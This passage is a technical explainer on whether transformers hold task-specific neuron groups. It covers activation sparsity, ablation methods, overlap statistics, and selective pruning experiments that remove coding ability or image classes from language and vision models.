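# Task-specific neuron clusters in transformers: what pruning and clustering show about modularity

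## What counts as a task-specific group of neurons

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models and many image classifiers. Its designers do not assign its parts to particular tasks. The same layers process French, Python code and questions about anatomy, and training alone determines what each unit in them does. Some units respond much more strongly to one kind of input than to others. Researchers want to know whether these units form modules, meaning groups that each serve one function and whose removal harms mainly that function.

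Whether a model's skills are in separate modules affects how we can study and change it. If one module handled arithmetic, someone could learn how the model adds by studying only that module. Someone who wanted to remove a dangerous skill could delete the module responsible. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) looked for an efficient way to remove high-risk abilities from language models, using coding as a low-risk test case. If the neurons behind a skill also support the model's other abilities, deleting them badly damages the model.

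### The MLP neuron

Each transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text or image, followed by an MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer), which processes each position separately. Researchers mostly search for specialised neurons in the MLP layers, which hold nearly two thirds of the parameters, according to *MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021).

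An MLP layer takes a vector x, the model's current representation of one position, and computes

MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights, and b₁ and b₂ are vectors of learned constants. The activation function σ works on each number separately: it lets positive values through and flattens negative ones. The vector in the middle, σ(W₁x + b₁), is usually several times wider than x, and each of its entries is one neuron. Neuron i has the activation

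aᵢ = σ(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where wᵢ is the neuron's own row of W₁. The neuron also owns a column of W₂. The layer multiplies that column by aᵢ and adds up the results over all neurons, so a neuron with activation zero contributes nothing. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, count 458,752 such neurons in Mistral 7B, a fairly small language model.

Most current language models use a gated version of this layer. *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples of the commonest variant, SwiGLU. In a gated layer a neuron's activation is the product of two weighted sums, one of which has passed through σ:

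aᵢ = (uᵢ · x) × σ(gᵢ · x)

This number can be negative, but it still scales the neuron's column in the last matrix. Researchers still read it just before that matrix.

On any one input, most activations are zero or close to it. The simplest activation function, ReLU, replaces every negative sum with exactly zero. In an untrained network the weights are random, so about half the sums are negative and about half the neurons are off. Training then switches off many more, although nothing in the training objective rewards zeros. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of zeros in a small language model rose from about 50% to 82% during training, and that it was 92.7% in the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-H. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that nine in ten inputs to T5-Large, an older language model, activated fewer than 5% of the neurons. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*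 (2022) reports the same pattern in vision transformers.

Gated layers rarely produce exact zeros, so researchers have to ask how many activations are small enough to ignore. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) zeroed the smallest activations until a model lost 1% of its performance. Models reached that point with 44% to 84% of their activations zeroed, and larger models generally tolerated more.

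Pochinkov and Schoots treat zero as a neuron's default value, which carries no information, and assume that the neuron matters when its activation departs from zero. If so, it makes sense to look for task-specific neurons by comparing activity on two kinds of input. Sparsity alone doesn't imply modularity, though, because every input could use a different 5% of the neurons regardless of its task.

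### Four claims

"Task-specific neurons" can mean any of the following:

- The neurons are more active on the task than on other inputs.
- The task depends on them. Performance falls when someone removes them, and it falls further than when the same number of random neurons goes.
- Other tasks do not depend on them.
- They sit together in a cluster, a group that an algorithm forms from neurons with similar weights or activations.

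An invented example shows how these come apart. Take a layer with four neurons and a model with two tasks, addition and French.

| Neuron | Mean activation, addition | Mean activation, French | Points of accuracy lost on addition if removed | Points lost on French if removed | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | X |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 30 | 0 | X |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 25 | 25 | Y |
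| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 0 | Y |

Neuron 1 is active during addition, but nothing depends on it. Perhaps later layers don't use its output, or another neuron supplies the same information. Neuron 2 is what people usually mean by a task-specific neuron. Neuron 3 matters equally for addition and French. Neuron 4 is active on half the inputs for each task, so its averages are equal. During addition it marks whether to carry a digit, but during French its activity doesn't affect the next word.

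A researcher who wants to find the two "addition neurons" could rank neurons by relative activity, which gives neurons 1 and 2. Removing them lowers the addition score by 30 points and leaves the French score unchanged, so the method appears to have worked even though neuron 1 is idle and neuron 4 is still in place. Ranking by damage to addition gives neurons 2 and 3, but removing them also lowers the French score. Only comparing the damage to both tasks identifies neurons 2 and 4. The clustering algorithm puts those two in different groups because neuron 2's weights are similar to neuron 1's.

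All of these gaps occur in real models. Armstrong and colleagues describe a method that picked neurons in multilingual models because they fire more often for a given language. They report that Le and Li intervened on these neurons and found almost no language-specific effect. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model choosing between "is" and "are". Many neurons may respond differently to "key" and "keys" without influencing the verb.

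A group of components can be necessary for a task without being specific to it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examined this by selecting the attention heads and whole MLP layers that mattered most for each of six tasks. Removing these usually hurt performance more than removing a random set of the same size and make-up, so the tasks did depend on them. But removing the components selected for a different task hurt nearly as much, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points under one selection method and 5.4 under another. When Li and Subramani selected individual neurons instead, performance on a task fell far more when they removed its own set than when they removed another task's. Whole layers are probably too coarse a unit for identifying task-specific groups.

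Neurons can be "together" by sitting near each other in a layer or by having similar weights, and clustering algorithms group them by weights. *Modularity in Transformers* (Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman, 2024) includes location in its definition of modularity, which requires that the parts for different functions be separable and that each part have a location. However, the order of neurons inside an MLP layer is arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues show that shuffling the neurons along with their weights leaves the output exactly the same. Armstrong and colleagues find language-selective neurons scattered through the layers, with at least one in every block of 128 neighbours. This makes the model harder to compress block by block, but leaves open whether those neurons have similar weights.

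### Removing a neuron

Researchers use ablation to test whether a task depends on a neuron. They overwrite the neuron's activation while the model runs and check how the answers change. There are three common ways to ablate a neuron.

- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over some set of inputs.
- Counterfactual ablation sets it to the value the neuron takes on an altered version of the same input, such as "The key on the table" in place of "The keys on the table".

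In selective pruning, Pochinkov and Schoots zero-ablate the neurons with the highest ratio of activity on the target data to activity on general data.

Different ablation methods don't measure quite the same thing. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that an ablation can do damage by deleting information the model needed and also by inserting a misleading value, which they call spoofing. To measure the effect of spoofing, they replaced attention heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small with whatever constant did the least harm. For the median component, this caused 11% of the harm of zero ablation and 33% of the harm of mean ablation. Most of the apparent importance under zero ablation therefore came from the bad replacement value. The problem should be milder for single neurons that are near zero most of the time, and serious for neurons that are always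 on.

Han and colleagues prefer counterfactual ablation because it keeps activations within their natural range. However, it requires matched pairs of inputs and removes only the information that differs within a pair. If a neuron is equally active for "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =", swapping one value for the other changes nothing, even if all subtraction depends on that neuron. Comparing the neuron's activity on arithmetic with its activity on general text, as a ratio, could well identify it. Han and colleagues report similar results with zero and mean ablation, and Li and Subramani, who mainly used zero ablation, reached the same conclusions with mean ablation. The choice of ablation method seems to affect the size of the measured effects more than their direction.

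### What counts as a task

In practice, a task is any set of inputs a researcher groups under one label. Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman use classes of images (fish, insects, vehicles), sources of text (medical papers, computer code, patents) and school subjects from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Armstrong and colleagues compare school subjects with languages. Han and colleagues use 46 types of problem, from subject–verb agreement to whether an object floats. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) covers models that handle both images and text, and its tasks are answering questions about a picture, reading the text in it, captioning it, and retrieval.

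Whether a study finds task-specific neurons can depend on which categories it treats as tasks. Armstrong and colleagues ran the same procedure twice on three models, first with four school subjects and then with English, Spanish, Chinese and code. They counted the neurons that had more than 60% of their activity in a single category. For school subjects, they found none among 939,008 neurons. For languages and code, the share was between 0.65% and 1.14%, depending on the model. Anyone who saw only one half of the experiment would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about modularity.

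Tasks differ in how much vocabulary they share. Chinese text and Python code have few words or symbols in common, whereas biology and physics questions are both mostly ordinary English. A neuron that prefers medical papers may therefore respond to medicine, or only to the vocabulary and style of journal articles. Similarly, comparing Python with general web text will pick out many neurons that serve all programming languages, so finding neurons specific to Python requires a comparison with other code.

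### Overlap and chance

Researchers use two measures of the overlap between a set of neurons A selected for one task and a set B selected for another. The shared fraction, |A∩B|/|A|, is the proportion of neurons in A that are also in B. The Jaccard overlap, |A∩B|/|A∪B|, is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

In the invented example, addition depends on neurons 2, 3 and 4, and French depends on neuron 3. The shared fraction is 1/3 for addition and 1 for French, while the Jaccard overlap, which is symmetric, is 1/3. When the sets are the same size, a shared fraction s corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of s/(2 − s), so two sets that share half their neurons have a Jaccard overlap of only a third. Papers that use different measures can therefore seem to disagree more than they do.

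Neither number means much without knowing what chance would give. Suppose a model has N neurons and both sets are random draws of pN neurons. Any neuron in A has probability p of being in B as well, so the expected number in both is p × pN = p²N. Dividing by the size of A gives the chance value of the shared fraction:

p²N / pN = p

The union contains pN + pN − p²N neurons, because adding the two sets counts the common neurons twice. The chance value of the Jaccard overlap is therefore about

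p²N / (2pN − p²N) = p / (2 − p)

For small p, this is about p/2. The set sizes in the main experiments differ by more than a factor of 100, so the chance values differ too.

| Share of neurons in each set | Chance shared fraction | Chance Jaccard overlap | Size used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.05% | Han and colleagues |
| 2% | 2% | 1.0% | Armstrong and colleagues |
| 12.5% | 12.5% | 6.7% | Pochinkov and colleagues (vision model, average) |

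A Jaccard overlap of 5% would be a hundred times chance in the top row and below chance in the bottom one.

The shared fraction is harder to interpret when the sets differ in size, because its chance value is the other set's share of all neurons. If A holds 6.5% of the neurons and B holds 18.5%, we would expect 18.5% of A's neurons to be in B by chance, but only 6.5% of B's neurons to be in A. The difference in set size is enough to explain this kind of asymmetry, regardless of what the tasks have in common.

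Random draws from the whole model are also a lenient baseline. Han and colleagues found that the neurons for all their kinds of reasoning were concentrated in the same middle and late layers. If two sets, each containing 2% of the model's neurons, were drawn at random from the same tenth of the model, they would share 20% of their neurons on average instead of 2%, and their Jaccard overlap would be about 11% instead of 1%, even if the tasks had nothing in common except where their neurons were. Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman make a more demanding comparison by also selecting neurons in the same way from a randomly initialised copy of the model. The copy has learned nothing, so any overlap in it must come from the architecture, the random weights and the data.

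## Removing coding ability from language models by selective pruning

Selective pruning began as a way to make a trained model forget something, and Pochinkov and Schoots tried it mainly on coding. It also tests for modularity. If a model writes code with neurons that do little else, deleting those neurons should ruin its predictions on code but barely affect those on other text. The skills are more separable when the gap between these two effects is larger.

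### Scoring the neurons

The method needs a sample of target data (code) and a sample of baseline data (general text). Pochinkov and Schoots run the model on both, for about 100,000 predictions of the next token (a word or piece of a word), and record each neuron's activation z. They then summarise how important the neuron is to a dataset, using one of four measures:

- Frequency is the share of tokens on which z is above zero.
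- Mean absolute value is the average of |z|.
- Root mean square is the square root of the average of z².
- Standard deviation is the square root of the average of (z − z̄)², where z̄ is the neuron's mean activation on that dataset.

The first three measure how often or how far a neuron's activation departs from zero. The standard deviation measures how much the activation varies. The reasoning is that a neuron with a constant value carries no information. Two hypothetical neurons, each read on ten tokens, show how much the choice of measure can matter.

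| Activations on ten tokens | Frequency | Mean absolute value | Root mean square | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 once, 0 nine times | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 1 every time | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The four measures gave similar results for MLP neurons in the OPT models but quite different results in the Galactica models. Pochinkov and Schoots settled on the mean absolute value, which worked most reliably.

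The score of a neuron is the ratio

score = importance on target data / (importance on baseline data + ε)

where ε is a small positive constant. Here are three more invented neurons, with ε = 0.01.

| Neuron | Mean absolute value, code | Mean absolute value, general text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.02 | 13.3 |
| C | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.2 |

Neuron A is by far the most active on code, but it is just as active on non-code data, so it has a low score and is not pruned. Neuron B is much less active, but it is pruned first because it is 20 times more active on code than on non-code data. Neuron C has the same ratio and would tie with B without ε, which lowers C's score because C is almost inactive on both datasets.

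The score depends only on activity, so it can rank an idle neuron at the top. But computing it requires no gradients, and Pochinkov and Schoots ran all their experiments on a single consumer graphics card.

### The pruning loop

At each step, Pochinkov and Schoots delete the highest-scoring neurons, 2% of the original number, by setting their incoming weights, outgoing weights and biases to zero. They then test the pruned model on both datasets, recompute every remaining neuron's score from its new activations, and repeat. After 50 steps, no MLP neurons are left. For comparison, they also delete neurons at random.

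The main measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of tokens for which the model's most probable guess is correct. A curve plots the drop in accuracy on code against the drop on general text after each pruning step. On the diagonal, the two drops are equal. The higher the curve rises above the diagonal, the more selective the pruning.

### Code against general text

Pochinkov and Schoots pruned four families of language model: Meta's OPT and Galactica, EleutherAI's Pythia, and RoBERTa, which fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. Their code samples came from GitHub and covered many programming languages. For general text, they used the Pile, a large mixed collection, and removed the documents labelled as coming from GitHub.

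All the curves lay above the diagonal, meaning that pruning reduced accuracy more on code than on general text. In the largest OPT model, with 6.7 billion parameters, pruning that cut accuracy on code by 80% cut accuracy on general text by about 20%. Perplexity, which rises as a model gives less probability to the correct token, had risen 64-fold on code by the time it doubled on the Pile.

That is a large difference, but pruning a self-contained coding module would have made code accuracy collapse before general accuracy fell at all. In OPT-6.7B, code accuracy had fallen by only about 35% when general accuracy had fallen by 5%, and the damage grew fairly smoothly as pruning went on. The neurons seem to range from mostly code to mostly text without a clear boundary. Some of the shared damage is unavoidable, since code contains many English comments and variable names, and the filtered Pile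 probably still contained some code.

Predicting the next token of a program is also a weak test of programming, because much of any source file consists of brackets, indentation and repeated names. Pochinkov and Schoots tried a version that ignores the 50 most common tokens and counts a prediction as correct if the right token is among the model's ten best guesses. The pruning looked slightly more selective on this version, so the result doesn't depend on punctuation alone. They leave open whether the pruned models lost knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text formatted like code.

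### MLP neurons and attention neurons

The same procedure works inside attention blocks. An attention head forms a weighted average of vectors from different positions and multiplies it by an output matrix. Pochinkov and Schoots treat each entry of the averaged vector as an attention neuron. These neurons have no activation function, so their values are negative as often as positive, which makes the frequency measure useless.

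The table shows the largest gap at any point in the 50 steps between the accuracy drop on code and the drop on the Pile. Dropout switches off random units at each training step.

| Model | MLP neurons | Attention neurons | Trained with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 | Yes |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 | Yes |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 | Yes |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 | No |

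In OPT, pruning MLP neurons was twice as selective as pruning attention neurons, while in Pythia the two were equally selective. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to make models more redundant and their abilities therefore harder to separate, but they found the opposite. They now suspect that dropout in the MLP layers makes neurons there more specialised. This is only a guess, because Pythia is the only model here trained without dropout, and its training data also differs from that of the others. Training two models that differ only in dropout would show whether dropout is the cause.

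Deleting whole attention heads was much less selective than deleting individual neurons. On the test that skips common tokens, the largest gap in OPT-1.3B after 20 steps was 65.6 for MLP neurons, 37.6 for attention neurons and 15.1 for heads. This fits Li and Subramani's finding that large components are mostly shared between tasks.

### Python against other code

Pochinkov and Schoots also tried to remove a language model's Python ability while keeping its general coding ability. Pruning separated these two abilities less well than it separated code from text. In an image classifier, however, it worked well for separating the recognition of birds from the recognition of other things.

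In earlier experiments on OPT and Galactica, Pochinkov used the area under each pruning curve to measure how separable two skills were. On his scale, 0% meant the two skills declined together and 100% meant one could be removed without affecting the other. Code and general text scored roughly 45–65% in smaller models and 65–75% in larger ones, while Python and code scored 0–20% and 20–35%. In the smallest models, selectively pruning Python worked hardly better than deleting neurons at random.

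Larger models may have more neurons for particular programming languages. But the general code dataset used as the baseline includes Python, so removing only Python would still have lowered the baseline score. The low figures therefore overstate how entangled Python is with other languages.

### Zero as a replacement value

Deleting a neuron fixes its activation at zero. Li and Janson showed that some of the resulting damage may come from the zero value itself rather than from the lost information.

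Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, measured how much the choice of replacement value matters when ablating attention neurons. Most of these neurons have activations centred on zero, but a minority do not, and some have two separate peaks. They ablated random attention neurons in four models, replacing each neuron's activation with zero, its mean, its most common value ("peak ablation") or values taken from random inputs. These are the top-1 accuracies, in percent, with half the attention neurons ablated; ViT is an image classifier.

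| Replacement value | OPT-1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 55.1 | 60.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| Most common value | 44.5 | 51.3 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| From random inputs | 26–30 | 18–27 | 16–25 | 39 |

In Mistral 7B, zero ablation causes a loss of about 12 points and peak ablation about 9, so roughly a quarter of the loss under zero ablation comes from using zero instead of the peak. The choice made no clear difference in the image classifier, and zero did better than the peak when 90% of RoBERTa's neurons were removed. For attention neurons, zero is usually slightly worse than the mean or the most common value, but much better than values from random inputs. Zero should suit OPT's MLP neurons better, because their activation function is ReLU and they are exactly zero most of the time.

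Llama 2, which has gated MLP layers, was harder to prune selectively. Pochinkov and Schoots used selective pruning on its 7-billion-parameter version to reduce toxic comments. The first step removed 0.5% of the MLP neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons. It cut toxic completions from 1.5% to none and lowered the score on the MMLU exam only from 33.6 to 33.0. After a second step of the same size, the MMLU score was zero and perplexity exceeded 100,000. They attribute this collapse to removing a few "critical" MLP neurons, probably ones with huge activations that affect how the model rescales its internal vectors between layers. Scoring neurons by ratio does not protect them from pruning. A neuron that averages 600 on the target data and 200 on the baseline data has a score of 3, so it may well be pruned early even though the whole model depends on it.

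### When other components compensate

Deletion can also do too little damage, because other parts of the model compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that, in factual recall, knocking out one attention layer made another contribute more to the answer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found partial, noisy compensation when single attention heads were removed and the model was run on ordinary text. Some of this compensation came from a small number of MLP neurons that normally erase the output of earlier components.

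*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines how GPT-2 small completes "John gave a drink to" after a sentence about Mary and John. Three attention heads contribute most to the answer "Mary". The model scores "Mary" 2.57 higher than "John", and removing all three heads changes that margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. The paper also proves that, while the main components are in place, a backup can be indistinguishable from a useless component in both its activation and the effect of ablating it.

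Perhaps no other units take over the work of the pruned ones. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. Other units, which the paper calls counterweights, opposed this effect even in the intact model. As the researchers weakened the main signal, the counterweights' opposition shrank in proportion, so the verdict changed less than the loss of the signal alone would suggest. Of the 81 downstream units they examined, 68 changed linearly with the main signal, and 52 of those were counterweights.

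On either account, ablating a neuron understates how much the intact model uses it. This is why Pochinkov and Schoots rescore after every step, so that a backup whose activity on code rises after the early deletions gets a higher score and is deleted in a later round. They also tried deleting all the selected neurons at once in OPT-1.3B, using scores from the intact model. At low levels of pruning, this worked about as well as the gradual version, which suggests that compensation has little effect at that stage. At higher levels, accuracy on code unexpectedly rose again as they deleted more neurons in a single step. Counterweights could explain that rise, although nobody has checked.

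### Learned weight masks

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, had earlier used training, rather than ranking neurons by activity, to find the parts of a network that a task needs. They freeze a trained network and attach a switch to every weight, which starts with a 90% probability of being on. They then train only the switches on a single task, with a penalty for each switch left on. The remaining weights form a mask for that task. Inverting the mask removes exactly those weights, which shows whether the other tasks needed them.

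Csordás and colleagues trained small networks to add two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. The networks learned addition twice, in nearly separate sets of weights, although learning it once and reusing it would have been more efficient. In a simple feed-forward network, deleting the weights for the first pair cut accuracy on that pair from 100% to 20% and left the second pair at 94%. In a recurrent network, accuracy after the deletion was 2% on the first pair and 100% on the second.

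When a network used the same inputs and outputs to add or multiply two numbers, the two operations shared many weights in the first and last layers and fewer in the middle. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on whether tasks have the same inputs and outputs than on whether they require the same computation.

The coding results are hard to interpret because code and English prose look very different. A model could use different neurons for each even where both require the same reasoning, such as tracking what a name refers to. This would also explain why Pochinkov and Schoots found Python and JavaScript hard to separate, since the two languages share many tokens. Selective pruning can show that a model uses different neurons for two kinds of text, but not that those neurons compute different things.

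Csordás and colleagues also give a reason to study weights instead of neurons. They compare neurons to wires because two tasks can send signals through the same neuron using different incoming weights. Deleting that neuron harms both tasks, so neuron pruning would miss the separation between their weights. However, their method requires training a mask for each task, and most of their networks were tiny by current standards. The networks included transformers trained to translate commands into actions and to solve maths problems. A mask trained on easy problems did badly on hard ones that follow the same rules, so the hard problems depended on weights of their own.

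Another problem with both masks and selective pruning is that many different choices of neurons may work. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) describes two attempts to shrink a 1.5-billion-parameter model by removing MLP neurons it could do without. One removed 12.5% of them, mostly from the early layers, and the other removed about 15%, mostly from the last layers. The two sets had only 86 neurons in common, while random sets of the same sizes would share about 4,700. Yet on one of the benchmarks, both pruned models got 84–86% of the answers right, compared with 88% for the original. If a model still performs well after neurons are removed, this shows only that it can work without them, and it may have been using them before.

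### Side effects in later work

In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct support since 2024 for task-specific neurons. In versions of Qwen2.5 specialised for maths or code, they compared each neuron's activity on the speciality with its activity on reading questions and everyday conversation. Deleting the 10% of MLP neurons that most favoured the speciality reduced accuracy on it to zero, while the models' other answers stayed fairly close to those of the unpruned model. Deleting the 35% that least favoured the speciality did less damage. The larger coding model still passed 43% of its programming tests, down from 85%.

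Siam and colleagues did not check whether removing the coding neurons also harmed maths, because they expected coding and maths to share neurons. Their comparison tasks are about as different from coding as language tasks can be, so the experiment is closer to separating code from text than to separating Python from code in general.

Their score has a different weakness from the ratio. It is the difference between the two average activations divided by the neuron's standard deviation, so a neuron averaging 0.5 on the target and 0.8 elsewhere can get the same score as one averaging 0.1 and 0.4, although the first is five times as active on the target. Siam and colleagues think that losing many such moderately useful neurons explains why performance falls faster after 15–20% pruning. Accuracy also understated the damage. With 35% of its neurons pruned, the larger maths model still solved 58%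 of the problems, but in nearly every case it kept repeating itself instead of stopping, often after giving the right answer.

In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) tested selective pruning on more closely related skills, using models from the Gemma and Llama families. They could remove grade-school maths and keep Python. But when they tried to remove Python and keep maths, the models produced nonsense after losing as little as 0.01% of their neurons, which is about 46 neurons in a model the size of Mistral 7B.

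Li and colleagues think the cause is that maths and coding share neurons. Sharing alone doesn't explain why only one direction failed, or how so few deletions could destroy a model's ability to write sentences. The result looks more like the collapse of Llama 2, in which a handful of neurons that the whole model depends on happened to score highly. If so, the failure comes from a flaw in the scoring, and we can infer little from it about how separable maths and coding are.

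The paper's own best method leaves every neuron in place. It records the typical activation range of each MLP neuron in a layer while the model works on the unwanted skill, then blocks the answer whenever all the activations fall inside those ranges. In most tests, this lowered performance on the target skill by more than 80% and on other skills by less than 10%. The pattern of activity across a whole layer evidently identifies the skill well, even where deleting individual neurons does not remove it cleanly.

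Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, also leave the model's weights unchanged. They train small networks to gate selected units, turning them down when the input concerns a fact the model should forget and leaving them mostly on otherwise. The units are entries in the vector that passes between layers, not MLP neurons, and the targets are facts, not skills, so the results apply only loosely to removing coding ability. They selected the 5% of units that varied most on the facts to be forgotten. Depending on the model, between 27% and 59% of these were also among the 5% that varied most on other facts, compared with 5% expected by chance. Even so, the selection mattered, because gating the same number of random units had almost no effect.

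Gating fewer units did not reliably reduce the side effects. In the Phi-3 model, general performance was 0.38 with 5% of units gated and 0.08 with 1%, because the gates suppressed those fewer units more strongly. Prenkaj and colleagues also found that some competing methods with near-perfect forgetting scores had broken the model, including one that scored 0.97 for forgetting and 0.00 for everything else.

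*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that pruning the weights selected for one ability sometimes impaired another, even though the sets selected for different abilities had Jaccard overlaps below 0.033. A weight can support a second ability without ranking among the most important weights for it. Measuring performance on the other task after each deletion, as Pochinkov and Schoots did, catches this kind of dependence, which comparing lists of selected neurons would miss.

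Pochinkov and Schoots did not test whether a pruned model could quickly relearn to code. Siam and colleagues retrained some of their pruned models, and the coding model that had fallen to 43% recovered to 68%, but it had lost only the neurons least related to code. Nobody in these studies retrained a model after deleting the neurons most specific to its skill, so it remains unknown whether a model that has lost its coding neurons would need to learn coding from scratch or could soon code using other neurons.

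## Image classes in a vision transformer

Image classes allow a finer comparison than code and English prose because they resemble each other to varying degrees. A beetle looks a lot like a spider, a little like a lizard and nothing like a wardrobe. Deleting a module for insects would leave the recognition of spiders intact. But if the deleted neurons respond to features such as thin legs, shells and leafy backgrounds, accuracy on spiders should fall too.

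Pochinkov and colleagues tried this on ViT-Base, a widely used vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, turns each into a vector, and processes the vectors much as a language model processes tokens. ViT-Base has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, for a total of 36,864, which is less than a tenth as many as Mistral 7B has.

### Pruning one superclass at a time

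The images came from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, grouped into 20 superclasses of five. The superclass "insects", for example, contains bees, beetles, butterflies, caterpillars and cockroaches. For each superclass, Pochinkov and colleagues selectively pruned the model until its accuracy on that superclass had fallen by 50%, then checked the effect on the other 19. They then repeated this for an 80% drop.

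The damage spread to similar classes. Accuracy on insects fell along with accuracy on the other invertebrates, which in CIFAR-100 are crabs, lobsters, snails, spiders and worms. Accuracy on fish fell along with accuracy on reptiles and aquatic mammals.

The fish result suggests that the shared neurons follow appearance more than biological relatedness. A dolphin is more closely related to a camel than to a trout, but photographs of dolphins and trout tend to show a smooth, tapering body and a lot of water. The reptiles include turtles and crocodiles, which people also often photograph in water. Pruning alone can't show whether the shared neurons respond to the bodies or to the water, but testing the pruned model on images of fish pasted onto dry land might.

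Pruning for class A also affected class B differently than pruning for B affected A. This could reflect a real asymmetry in the model. If recognising B takes only some of the neurons that A needs, deleting A's neurons could remove all of B's, while deleting B's would remove only some of A's. But the stopping rule could produce the same result, because pruning stops at a fixed fall in accuracy and some classes need far more neurons deleted than others to reach it. The sets that Pochinkov and colleagues compared contained 12.5 ± 6.0% of the neurons. A class at the upper end of that range would lose about 6,800 neurons and one at the lower end about 2,400, so we'd expect the larger deletion to do more damage overall. Deleting the same number of neurons for both classes would remove this difference in size.

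At the 80% target, pruning was less selective and reduced accuracy on other classes more. Pruning for code had similar results. The method deletes the most specific neurons first, so each further step removes neurons that matter more to other classes. Some neurons seem to serve mostly one superclass, but much of the model's ability to recognise that superclass seems to depend on shared neurons. Alternatively, accuracy on everything may start to collapse once enough neurons are missing, whichever they are. Random deletions of the same size would help to distinguish between these explanations.

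### Rockets, mushrooms and birds

Pruning a single class can look much more selective. Pochinkov and Schoots removed two individual CIFAR-100 classes to compare selective pruning with other unlearning methods. These are the accuracies in percent.

| Class removed | That class, before | That class, after | Other classes, before | Other classes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | 93.9 | 0.0 | 89.8 | 89.4 |
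| Mushroom | 94.7 | 3.0 | 89.8 | 89.5 |

A model retrained from scratch without rockets scores 90.1 on the other classes, so pruning came close to the ideal result. Training the original model for five more epochs on everything except rockets worked much worse. The model still recognised 60.1% of the rockets, and its accuracy on the other classes fell to 85.5. Pochinkov and Schoots also ran an attack that uses a model's outputs to predict whether an image was in its training data. It flagged 98.6% of the rocket images before pruning and 3.8% afterwards, compared with 3.2% for the retrained model.

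These figures fit the superclass results better than they seem to, because the accuracy on "other classes" is an average over 99 classes and barely changes when accuracy on a few of them falls sharply. CIFAR-100 puts rockets in a superclass with lawn mowers, streetcars, tanks and tractors. If accuracy on each of those four had fallen by 10 points and nothing else had changed, the average would have dropped by 40/99, or about 0.4 points, which matches the drop in the table. The damage may instead have been spread evenly or fallen on other classes. Only a class-by-class breakdown, like the one in the superclass experiment, can show which happened.

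Pochinkov and Schoots pruned two vision transformers, ViT-Base and the larger ViT-Large, to forget 56 bird classes out of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and keep the rest. They describe the separability as high. But birds share feathers, beaks and a general shape that most of the other ImageNet classes lack, so the task is more like separating code from English than separating Python from other code. Removing eagles while keeping kites and vultures would be a closer match to the Python experiment.

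### The printed score

There is an oddity in how Pochinkov and colleagues write down the score that ranks the neurons. In the original method, a high score means that a neuron is more important for the target data than for the baseline data. The vision paper prints the ratio the other way up:

score = importance on baseline data / (importance on target data + ε)

Deleting the neurons with the highest values of this score would remove the ones that matter least for the target. In the insect run, insects would then be among the last classes affected. The results show the opposite, and the paper's description of the method matches the original version. The most likely explanation is an error in the formula. The 2023 work on code has the reverse mismatch. Its formula puts the target data in the numerator, but its text twice describes the ratio as baseline to target.

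The paper doesn't link to the code that produced its results, which would show how the score was calculated. The PyPI page for *taker*, a pruning library that appears to be Pochinkov's, lists support for ViT and Mistral 7B, the two models in the paper. The page's example takes one dataset to "focus" on and another to "cripple", deletes 2% of the MLP neurons at a time and sets ε to 0.001. The page doesn't give the formula for the score.

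Another possibility is that the code computed the printed ratio and deleted the neurons with the *lowest* values. That would give almost the same ranking as the original method, except for neurons that are nearly always inactive. In the invented example from the section on coding, neuron C averaged 0.002 on code and 0.0001 on general text. With ε = 0.01, the original score protected it from pruning. The printed score gives these values:

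| Neuron | Printed score |
|---|---|
| A (equally active on both) | 1.0 |
| B (20 times more active on code) | 0.05 |
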